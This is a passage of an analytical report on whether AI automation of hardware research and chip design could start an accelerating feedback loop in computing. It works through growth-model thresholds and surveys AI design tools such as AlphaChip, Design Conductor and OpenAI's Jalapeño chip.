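A system that beats every engineer at optimising circuits but cannot choose a specification fails Nilsson's test and falls short of the standard definition of HLMI, of R&D automatability for chip design, and of researcher parity. If its other abilities were strong enough, it could still be AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which does not test chip design. It could also be AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, if choosing specifications made up no more than a tenth of the tasks in any occupation. Even then, the system could not run the loop alone, because human architects would still have to choose the specification. Cheaper hardware, which solved the expensive machine's problem, would not solve this one, and neither would more copies.

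But the AI might not need much human help. The specification for a chip that runs AI researchers could be fairly simple, because the machines that design the chip will also use it. A few human architects might keep a very large number of machine designers busy. Whether this would be enough to start an intelligence explosion depends on how much of the work is automated and how that share grows.

A harder case is a machine that matches chip designers but not lithography researchers, who work out how to print finer patterns on silicon. R&D automatability holds for chip design but not for process technology. The machine does not reach researcher parity, which covers all hardware research. It could still be AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which compares it with a well-educated adult, since such adults are not usually lithography researchers.

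The machine could start the chip technology loop by one of Ord's two routes, since better designs can improve chips without any change in the factory. A formula that Cunningham and colleagues use for software shows how far that might go. They consider two algorithms that are both necessary, where AI can improve only one of them. If the computing costs of the two add up, the overall efficiency A is given by

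$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms. However large A₂ becomes, A can never exceed A₁. Chips could follow the same pattern. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that better design could in principle eliminate half the energy a chip uses and that only better manufacturing could reduce the other half. Even perfect design would then only double the chip's efficiency. After that, the machine designers would have to wait for human lithography researchers.

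Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Its size depends on how much chips can improve without new manufacturing methods, and a large enough spurt could help machines learn the missing skill. The machine designers would still have started the loop, but it could stall before becoming an explosion.

### Which definition the loop needs

The speed argument's only assumption about ability is that machines can do the research behind each hardware doubling, at first no faster than people. This is researcher parity. The argument depends on how much research all the machines together produce for the money available, not on whether any one of them could pass for a person. Thorstad, who argues against the explosion, also describes it as starting from machines that can improve their own intelligence, with no requirement that they match people at anything else.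 Even when people name AGI as the trigger, their reason usually concerns research. Vinding describes a common belief that AGI would let machines take over the design of smarter machines, so that human slowness would no longer hold progress back.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same conclusion with an explicit model. They separate a "narrow" capability, C₁, which helps to improve algorithms, from a "broad" capability, C₂, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Progress in algorithmic efficiency, A, keeps accelerating without extra help if

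$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} > 1$$

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%, and Ȧ is the rate at which algorithms improve. The first term describes how past progress affects the pace of new progress, and it is lower when good ideas become harder to find. The second multiplies the effect of better algorithms on research ability by the effect of research ability on progress. C₂ does not appear. The model is about software, but the same reasoning holds for the chip technology loop if A stands for the quality of chips, so an AI system can improve the chips it runs on without having unrelated skills such as teaching a class or running a hotel.

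Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such a clean division is a strong simplification. A machine may not be able to become a good researcher without becoming good at many other things. A chip architect has to guess what customers will want in two years, negotiate with a factory, and remember why the team rejected a layout six months ago. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories, a serious weakness on a project that lasts a year or more. Some of the general abilities in the AGI tests are therefore probably necessary for researcher parity, but others may not be. A system that was deaf but otherwise perfect would score below 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test and might still be an excellent chip designer.

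General ability could also speed up the hardware loop by bringing in money to fund it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which its owners spend on more computing power. New factories and data centres are expensive, and an AI system useful only for designing chips would earn less than one that could work in every office. However, investors could also fund the hardware loop in advance, as they fund much of AI development today.

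The case for requiring general ability is much stronger for the chip production loop, because machines that matched every hardware researcher could do little of the loop's physical work. The physical jobs on Nilsson's list are a better guide to this loop's threshold than any definition limited to research.

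## Whether partial automation of hardware research is enough

Loosemore and Goertzel expected only ordinary growth until a machine could do research on its own. The example of machines that instantly finish half of the engineers' work supports their view, assuming the engineers' half takes just as long however much the machines produce. But if extra work by machines can partly make up for scarce human work, machines might start an intelligence explosion even if their share of the research stayed fixed at less than half.

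Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) calculated how large that minority has to be in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They divide the economy into sectors, including software research and hardware research, and let machines do a share of the tasks in each. They call growth explosive if it becomes faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. With their figures, growth becomes explosive once machines do about 20% of hardware research, even if they do nothing else in the economy.

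### How a fifth of the work could be enough

Consider hardware research alone. Let H be the computing power that a dollar buys, M the number of machine researchers and L the number of human ones. Machines do a share f of the tasks and people do the rest. Davidson and colleagues combine the tasks with a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas, which gives a total research effort, R, of

$$R = M^{f} L^{1-f}$$

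If machines do 20% of the research tasks (f = 0.2) and people do the rest, doubling the number of machine researchers raises research effort by about 15%, and having a thousand times as many raises it fourfold. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, but adding machines always helps.

Research also gets harder as hardware gets better. The growth rate of hardware, g, is

$$g = \frac{c\,R}{H^{\beta}}$$

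where c is a constant and β measures diminishing returns. With β at 0.2, researchers need to put in about 15% more effort after each doubling to keep up the same pace.

Better hardware closes the loop by running more machines. As in Solomonoff's model, a fixed budget then pays for more machine researchers, so M rises in proportion to H. If the number of engineers stays constant, g then changes in proportion to

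$$H^{\,f-\beta}$$

Every doubling of H multiplies research effort by 2^f and the difficulty of further progress by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if f is above β, and more time if f is below it. With β at 0.2, the threshold for f is 20%.

The waits between doublings form the same kind of series as in the speed argument. If the first wait is D years and f is above β, they add up to

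$$T = \frac{D}{1 - 2^{-(f-\beta)}}$$

The table uses two years for D and holds the number of engineers and the computing budget constant.

| Share of hardware research done by machines | Change in the wait after each doubling | Total of all the waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% longer | No limit |
| 10% | 7% longer | No limit |
| 20% | None | No limit |
| 25% | 3% shorter | 59 years |
| 30% | 7% shorter | 30 years |
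| 50% | 19% shorter | 11 years |
| 100% | 43% shorter | 4.7 years |

With 100% of hardware research automated, the result is slightly longer than the four years of the original speed argument, because the research keeps getting harder. With 25% automated, growth is still explosive by Davidson and colleagues' definition, but nobody would notice for a long time. After 20 years, hardware would have doubled 12 times, compared with 10 times at a steady two-year pace.

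In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also say that just above the threshold, growth may take many decades to become explosive. Their condition shows whether growth would eventually become faster than exponential if the automated shares stayed fixed, but not when machines will reach those shares.

### Adding software and the rest of the economy

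Machines that can do a fifth of hardware research will probably be doing other work too. According to Davidson and colleagues, three things determine whether growth explodes: the share of tasks that machines do in each sector, the diminishing returns in each field of research, and labour's share of national income. In a simplified economy with four sectors, the condition is

$$\frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_A}{s\,\beta_A} + f_Y > 1$$

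H stands for hardware research, S for software research, A for research in all other fields, and Y for the production of ordinary goods and services. Labour's share of income, s, is about 60%.

Suppose that machine labour rises by 1 per cent. Hardware research effort then rises by f_H per cent, which improves hardware by f_H/β_H per cent before rising difficulty uses up the gain. Software improves by f_S/β_S per cent in the same way, so the same chips can run more machines. Better technology in other fields and more machine workers in production raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Extra output also pays for more buildings and tools, which raise output again, so s appears in the formula. Each term is the percentage that one sector adds to machine labour in the next round. If the terms add up to more than 1, each round produces a bigger gain than the one before.

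The weights follow from the estimates of β. For hardware, β is 0.2, so the weight is 5. For software, β is about 1, in line with Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which estimates that doubling software research effort roughly doubles software quality. For the whole economy, β is about 3.4, which gives other research a weight of about 0.5. Production has a weight of 1.

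| Where machines do a share f of the tasks | Left side of the condition | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Hardware and software research | 5f + f = 6f | 17% |
| All four sectors | 5f + f + 0.5f + f = 7.5f | 13% |

Hardware research therefore matters most by far. Davidson and colleagues estimate that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. Their simplified formula gives hardware research ten times the effect of research in other fields and five times the effect of production.

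Growth would speed up well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that automating 8% of tasks across the economy would double its long-run growth, and automating 13% would make it explosive. Growth rises this steeply because each gain produces further gains. At 8%, the left side of the condition is 0.6, so a 1% gain in machine labour leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. At 13.3%, the series no longer has a finite sum.

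The 13% threshold also depends on people using rising output to pay for more computing and more research. If the owners of AI spent all the extra income on something else, only the hardware and software terms would be left, and the threshold would go back up to 17%. The hardware-only case needs a steady budget, though not a growing one, because a better chip design cannot run extra AI researchers until somebody buys the chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that better algorithms improve every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only the chips that companies buy from then on. The formula above leaves out that delay and the time that factories need.

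### Where the figure of 0.2 comes from

The estimate of β for hardware comes from the history of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it took to sustain this growth. They divided the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year, which is the basis of the fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites. Transistor counts grew by a steady 35% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2.

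The value for chip research was the lowest in any field that Bloom and colleagues studied, compared with 7.2 for one measure of corn yields. The productivity of chip research still fell quickly, because demand for better chips was so strong that the industry kept spending more on research.

The result depends on which research counts. Using Bloom and colleagues' alternative measures, the threshold for hardware research alone ranges from 14% to 39%.

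| Research spending counted | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's spending, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 14% |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 19% |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates and newer firms | 26-fold | 22% |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 39% |

The Intel figure is probably the least reliable guide to the industry. Because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of semiconductor research spending in 1971, much of the increase reflects the growth of one young company.

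Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that even the estimate of an 8-fold increase is fragile. They halve it because many semiconductor patents have nothing to do with transistor density. If they also suppose that the most talented people moved to software, leaving the average chip researcher a quarter as productive, the increase disappears. They think it extremely unlikely that the true increase was zero, and offer the exercise only to show how much the estimate leaves out. But if chip research did need less extra effort than Bloom and colleagues thought, β is below 0.2 and less automation is enough for the hardware loop.

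Guzey and colleagues also object to the definition of an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each adds a fixed number. The definition matters for claims about whether human creativity is running out, but much less for the loop, which depends on how much effort each doubling takes.

A more serious problem is that research needs laboratories and equipment as well as thinking. Forethought starts from an estimate that chip technology recently doubled about five times for each doubling of total research inputs (β = 0.2). If human thinking makes up only 60% of those inputs, doubling it alone gives about three doublings of chip technology. Machines that can only think would then have to do about a third of the intellectual work, instead of a fifth.

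Forethought thinks the figure of three might roughly double, because better chips also let companies train more capable models. It then lowers the estimate to about four because the easiest improvements will already have been made, and suggests a further cut because the current way of making chips may be near its physical limits. Four doublings would put the threshold for partial automation at 25%. Forethought gives about a 65% chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate on its own if AI did all the research, and about 75% if it ran together with the software loop. These are rough judgments, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

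### When people's tasks hold up the machines

The thresholds depend heavily on the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which enough machine work can always make up for scarce human work. Suppose instead that hardware research is a series of steps, each of which must finish before the next begins. If machines do 20% of the work instantly and people do the other 80% as before, a project that took 100 days takes 80. Research goes 1.25 times as fast, and adding machines cannot make it any faster. The time per doubling falls from two years to about 19 months and stays there, or grows if the research gets harder.

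Most research probably falls between these extremes. Forethought's formula for combining computing power and labour in AI research can also describe tasks done by machines and people. Its substitution parameter, ρ, is −1 for the strict chain and 0 for Cobb-Douglas. If machines do an unlimited amount of work on 20% of the tasks, research can go at most 1.75 times as fast when ρ is −0.4, and three times as fast when ρ is −0.2. Any value below zero limits how much a fixed share of automation can speed up research, so the 20% threshold fails if human tasks are even slightly hard to replace. The loop could still speed up research considerably before reaching that limit.

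The economist Chad Jones argues that such bottlenecks are strong in practice. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a set of tasks in which the slow ones, which they call "weak links", hold back the whole. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites their paper for the prediction that AI will raise output by about 4% by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

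In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the idea to research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. If chip research works like this, the threshold is much closer to researcher parity than to 20%.

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks slow growth, because each additional machine worker raises output by less than the last. They call this effect "endogenous dampening". But they find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

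The strict chain gives a rough idea of how fast the human share of the work must fall. Suppose the machines finish their tasks instantly, the number of engineers stays constant and β is 0.2. Each doubling then needs about 15% more research than the last. To keep the waits between doublings from growing, the human share has to fall by about 13% with each doubling. For an explosion it has to fall faster, more than halving every five doublings, by which time hardware is 32 times better. If people start with 80% of the work, they must be doing less than 40% after five doublings and less than 20% after ten.

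Whether AI can halve the human share of hardware research in time depends on how much new ability comes with more computing power. *GATE* assumes that training on more computation lets AI do more kinds of task. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance, and studies cited in *GATE* found that this amount halves every 9 to 16 months. Five hardware doublings take ten years at today's pace, and better algorithms would add the equivalent of 7 to 13 more over that period. So the human share might well halve in time, but some tasks could resist automation however much computation a company used. Deciding what to build may be one of them, and a process engineer's experiments on real wafers are another.

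Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a problem that would remain even if machines did everything. In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work among them and combine the results.

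Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". If it improves as quickly as the number of machine researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies to chips. A better simulator lets thousands of machine designers test their ideas at once, so chip design may be close to the first case. Process research is harder to do in parallel, because engineers have to wait for a factory to finish one trial before they can learn from it.

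These objections do not mean that AI must match human researchers before an explosion can start. Machines that did 60% of hardware research, with the share rising, could start one even if they had never matched the best engineers at the rest. But the 20% figure is best treated as a lower estimate that applies when people and machines can substitute for each other fairly easily.

### Computers already help to design computers

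Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, and no intelligence explosion has followed. That could mean that the feedback is real but weak, or that it works differently than in the models.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied to a reader who thought Moore's law was already a self-improving process because chip engineers use computers. He asked how much longer the next generation of chips would take if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, ten years out of date. He also asked how much time they would save with computers from 2018, in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how they worked. He guessed that neither would make much difference, with a new generation taking perhaps 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18.

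As an example of feedback that does not keep going, Yudkowsky described a man who buys a single bond and spends the interest. The man uses his earnings to increase his earnings only once, so his income does not compound. Yudkowsky compared this to a program that makes itself faster once and never improves again. He then wrote that "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers." He imagined the engineers as software running on the company's own chips, so that chips from six doublings in the future would make them work 64 times as fast.

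Yudkowsky's question can also be used to estimate the automated share, f. If computing power doubles every 18 months, computers become about 100 times as powerful in ten years. In the Cobb-Douglas model, this speeds up research by a factor of 100^f. If the next doubling takes 17 months instead of 18, f is about 1%, far below the threshold. If f were 20%, the same computers would shorten the doubling time from 18 months to about 7.

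Yudkowsky admitted he did not know how Intel worked, and readers challenged his guess. One reader who had worked in process engineering at Intel thought more computing power led to faster progress, probably almost in proportion. He expected computers from ten years in the future to make design cycles hundreds of times faster, but he doubted much of the physical experimentation behind new manufacturing processes would speed up at all. A single value of f for all hardware research therefore looks too simple, since better computers may speed up design a lot but process technology very little.

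The economist Robin Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was using "recursive" both for loops in which each factor helps the next one grow and for accelerating growth, though many of these loops never accelerate. Hanson also called the model of software engineers extremely stark because it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky answered that he did not use "recursion" to mean acceleration, and that a loop could get stuck for a very long time if its output stopped growing.

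The explosion condition makes Hanson's distinction exact. A loop exists whenever f is above zero, but it accelerates only when f is above β. In Yudkowsky's two cases, f is close to zero for engineers who use computers and equal to 1 for engineers who are software. Partial automation covers the values in between, which neither he nor Hanson discussed in their exchange.

The lack of an explosion so far is consistent with the model, but past automation affects how to interpret the 20% threshold. Computers contributed to Moore's law while Bloom and colleagues were measuring it, so some of the 35% annual growth may have come from machines. Suppose computers did a steady 10% of the research throughout. The true β would then be 0.28 instead of 0.2, and machines would have to do 28% of the research. They would have to take over another 18% of the total, which is a fifth of the 90% that people were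 still doing. The 20% threshold therefore refers to the work that people do now, and does not count automation that engineers have long relied on.

Programs now place gates and route wires, work that engineers once did by hand and that probably made up more than a fifth of a chip designer's job in the early 1970s. If the Cobb-Douglas formula held and the list of tasks had stayed the same, progress in chip design should have begun to accelerate. Instead, transistor counts kept growing at the same rate while research effort rose 18-fold. The most likely reason is that chips with billions of transistors created new work for people, such as verification, about as fast as machines took over the old work. If that continues, AI would have to take over new tasks as they appear, as well as today's.

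### Would a machine bother to design its own chips?

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009) that a machine trying to improve its own hardware would do better to earn money and buy its chips from Intel. He estimated that about 30,000 people were working on AI-related science, so one human-level machine would add almost nothing to progress. It could improve much faster by working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware every year.

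Hall thought this would remain true as machines improved. A machine might get better at building chips, but Intel would too, partly because it could use cheap machine researchers of its own. The ability a lone machine needed to overtake the market would therefore keep rising.

This is a good argument against the idea that a single machine in a laboratory could overtake the world by redesigning its own processor. It is much weaker against the hardware loop, which does not require any machine to make its own chips. If Intel, Nvidia and TSMC use machine researchers and sell the resulting chips to the companies that run those researchers, the loop operates through the market. Davidson and colleagues' condition describes this kind of economy, in which people buy machine labour, use it for research and production, and spend part of the proceeds on more of it.

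Hall also estimated an upper limit on growth by imagining that all 30,000 researchers resigned and used their salaries to rent computers for machines that replaced them. If hardware got cheaper at the rate of Moore's law and software improved equally fast, the machines would be doing the work of about 5 billion people after ten years. But this assumes that hardware keeps improving at its old pace while the workforce available to improve it grows more than 100,000-fold. If even a small part of that workforce moved into hardware research, Moore's law would probably speed up, unless the bottlenecks that Jones describes prevented it. Hall did expect bottlenecks, with the slowest-improving part of the system limiting the rest.

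## How much of hardware design machines do now

An AI system can now turn a page of requirements into the layout of a small processor in half a day, and some commercial chips contain circuits that AI models redesigned. People still choose what to build and decide when a design is ready for the factory. Research on manufacturing is harder to judge because chipmakers publish much less about it.

### Layout

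Chip designers first used machine learning for layout. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, the main suppliers of design software released AI-enhanced versions of their tools in the early 2020s. These tools run the placement and routing programs many times with different settings, and learn from each run what to try next. Engineers set the targets and constraints.

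Most of the published gains from AI design tools come from customers whom the tools' suppliers quote. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a blog post that surveys AI at each stage of chipmaking, collects several. Samsung used Synopsys's tool to make a design for its 2-nanometre process 12% faster and 5% smaller, and to cut the design's power use by 25%. At Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, one engineer finished in ten days a job that used to take several engineers months. Many other customers find only that the tools do no worse than manual tuning.

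Even a large saving on one design task can be a small part of a project's total labor. Nvidia's NVCell lays out standard cells, the small blocks, such as single logic gates, from which designers build larger circuits. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that NVCell did overnight, on a single graphics processor, a job that had taken eight engineers about ten months, and that its cells match or beat human ones in size, power and speed. That saves about 80 engineer-months. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a leading-edge chip takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. If 300 people work for two years, the project takes 7,200 engineer-months, of which NVCell saves about 1%.

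### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip handles one step of chip layout, the placement of macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. A neural network puts the macros on a grid one at a time. A conventional program then arranges the much smaller standard cells around them and scores the result for wire length, density and congestion. The network learns by trial and error to improve this score. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, AlphaChip's developers reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts that equalled or beat those of human engineers on every key measure. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that Google had used it for three generations of the TPU, its own AI chip.

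Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested AlphaChip on public designs in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Human experts and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, both did better. Annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps the ones that help, and sometimes keeps a harmful one to avoid getting stuck.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, three of AlphaChip's developers, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), replied that the critics had not run the method as published. They said the critics had skipped pre-training (in which the network is first trained on other designs), used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, and stopped training before the results settled. They also said the critics' test designs did not resemble modern chips.

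Cheng and colleagues reran the study and published a revised version in late 2025. They started from the pre-trained network that Google had released, raised the number of collecting processes from 26 to 256, doubled the length of training and added 7-nanometre designs. Annealing and the human experts still beat AlphaChip with far less computing. The score that AlphaChip learns from was also a poor predictor of a finished chip's speed, power and area. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which outsiders had reproduced the *Nature* results.

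The revised study answers most of the developers' complaints. Google's use of AlphaChip in production shows that its engineers find the layouts good enough to build, but it doesn't show that another method would have done worse. The result matters less for the hardware loop than the heated argument suggests, because annealing is also a computer program and the dispute is largely about which program should help place the blocks.

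Two of AlphaChip's developers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence, which wants to automate all of chip design, from architecture to layout. Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company, imagines chip design taking days instead of two to three years in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. The founders say they are aiming for the chip technology loop itself. These are aims rather than results. The founders also argue, according to Sequoia's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, that AlphaChip found curved and doughnut-shaped arrangements that human designers would not have risked.

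### Rewriting circuits

Language models work at an earlier stage, on the text that describes a circuit. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an early example, uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best ones. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had suggested removing unneeded bits in the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming TPU. Google's designers checked the change and accepted it. The gain was small because the standard design software found the same saving by itself at a later stage.

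By November 2026 the gains were larger. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026), OpenAI reported that its model had rewritten parts of AMD's flagship graphics processor, improving their power, performance and area by up to 14% over versions AMD had already heavily optimised. OpenAI describes this as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacture and saved others for later chips. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

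The 14% is the best result, and OpenAI itself made the comparison with a year of progress. But AMD's decision to manufacture the changes is strong evidence that they work. It also makes out of date the assessment in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, which in June 2026 described language models that write chip logic as still at the benchmark stage.

Circuit rewriting suits AI because software can check the results. OpenAI's model used Synopsys tools to prove that each new circuit behaved exactly like the old one and to measure its speed, power and size. A model can therefore try many versions without an engineer reading each one. No such tool can check whether a company has chosen the right circuit to build.

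### From a specification to a processor

Other systems attempt the whole design. Krishna and colleagues at the company Verkor gave their AI agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a simple processor that would run the free RISC-V instruction set. They specified the number of pipeline stages and a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz, and asked for the highest possible score on CoreMark, a common speed test. Twelve hours later the agent had produced layouts ready to send for manufacturing, the fastest of which ran at 1.48 GHz. Its CoreMark score was about that of an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011.

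The agent wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then wrote each module along with its tests. Next it ran programs on the simulated processor and compared every step with Spike, a trusted RISC-V simulator. In one case, the processor jumped to a new place in a program but still carried out an instruction that it should have discarded. The agent used a recording of the simulated signals to trace the error to the faulty logic. Once the tests passed, it changed the logic to raise the clock rate and took several versions to layout to compare them.

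When Krishna and colleagues reported the processor in March 2026, they had checked it only in simulation, and nobody had manufactured it. Its layout followed an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. The agent also made mistakes that an experienced designer would avoid. It sometimes read Verilog as if the lines ran one after another, like an ordinary program, and once concluded that deleting lines would make the circuit faster. When the document left out a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes built a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide such systems.

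Some people in the industry objected that the language models' training data had probably included open RISC-V designs. That objection is weaker for the next version of the system. Krishna, Krishna and Chin reported in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) that it spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method Google announced in March 2026 for compressing a language model's working memory. The team knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units and fits on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. In this project the agent worked out the architecture itself from a short brief that named the algorithm, the FPGA and the clock rate.

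Because computing power was limited, the agent could test the full system only on very short texts of 64 tokens. It also sometimes aimed for clock rates that were too high. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck, and their only remedy was for the designers to think through the main constraints before the agent started.

Redwood, from Architect Labs, is a more ambitious accelerator for running AI models in robots and other small devices. Two human architects wrote the specification. *Redwood* (2026) reports that the company's AI system then wrote the logic, the tests, the formal proofs and the software that runs on the chip in under two weeks, with no human help below the specification. When the architects changed the specification, the system had a new, checked version running within 48 hours.

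Redwood had not reached tape-out when Architect Labs announced it in August 2026. It runs on an FPGA at 250 MHz. The company says a manufactured version would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, but R&D World explains that this compares measurements of the Nvidia chip with a model of Redwood on a Samsung process. The tests of each block covered at least 95% of the situations on a checklist. There could still be bugs in the untested situations or in ones missing from the checklist.

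AI-designed chips have reached tape-out on a small scale. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing a group of consumer AI agents, went from an empty project to tape-out in five weeks of evenings and weekends. The design went onto a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many people share to cut the cost.

The human role in these projects is fairly consistent. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (October 2026), the human set the goals, suggested approaches such as starting several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design and testing, including 115 simulations, 40 FPGA versions and 4 runs on a physical board.

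Approving the work is hard partly because requests can be ambiguous. Wang gives the example of an engineer who asks an AI to speed up a circuit but "preserve throughput". This could mean one result on every clock cycle, or a certain average rate when data arrive in bursts. An AI that picks the wrong meaning can write tests that assume the same meaning, and the circuit will pass them all. A second AI may not catch the error if it misreads the request in the same way.

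### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is the best evidence so far, because it is a large commercial chip that engineers have manufactured and measured. OpenAI designed it for inference (running trained AI models to answer requests), not for training new ones. According to OpenAI (2026), the company designed the chip, Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied networking technology, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

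The timeline below combines OpenAI's announcements with two accounts from August 2026. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers OpenAI's talk at a chip conference. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) is by Shan, Xie, Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, who visited OpenAI's laboratory.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins to hire a chip team |
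| Late 2024 | The team settles on an architecture concept |
| Early 2025 | Engineers start using OpenAI's o3-mini model to improve circuits |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| June 2026 | OpenAI unveils the chip, with samples running in the laboratory |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes the first performance results |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2027 | Production increases, with most of the output late in the year |

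OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. ServeTheHome reports that the nine months began with the first logic code. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring, which is also fast for a leading-edge chip.

AI explains only part of that speed. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports an interview in which OpenAI's president said he did not think the models had found anything that human designers could not have. He said engineers would look at a change and say "Yeah, this was on my list", but would have needed another month to get to it. If the models saved one month, the nine-month project went about 11% faster than it would have without them.

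OpenAI also says AI shortened the cycles of design, measurement and checking, so the true saving could be larger. But Shan and colleagues credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a strong team as well as AI, and Broadcom had years of experience with such chips. Nobody ran the same project without AI, so its contribution can't be separated from the others.

The gains in individual circuits are easier to measure. OpenAI told the Hot Chips conference that AI-assisted designs beat human ones by 56% on a multiplier for 16-bit numbers, 21% on a circuit that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers, and 10% on a 32-bit accumulator, which keeps running totals. These figures combine power, performance and area. The gains in larger units were smaller. The matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic in an AI model, shrank by 10%. For the vector unit, OpenAI reported a saving of 8% in August and 13%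 in November.

The effect on the whole chip is smaller still. If the two units together took up 40% of the chip and AI made both 10% smaller, the chip would shrink by 4%. By comparison, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems OpenAI chose for comparison. Most of that advantage probably comes from the architecture and newer memory. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's later Rubin chip would be a fairer comparison. Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt than Rubin, though OpenAI supplied the numbers and the workload was fairly easy.

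AI also wrote kernels, the programs that carry out a model's basic operations on the chip. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than kernels by human experts. Kernels are software, so they do not count as hardware research, but they influenced the hardware. OpenAI gave the chip a clear and predictable structure so that AI could program it. AI could then plan the placement and timing of work, which would be very laborious for a person. Using AI, the team got three models outside its original production plan running well on the chip within two months.

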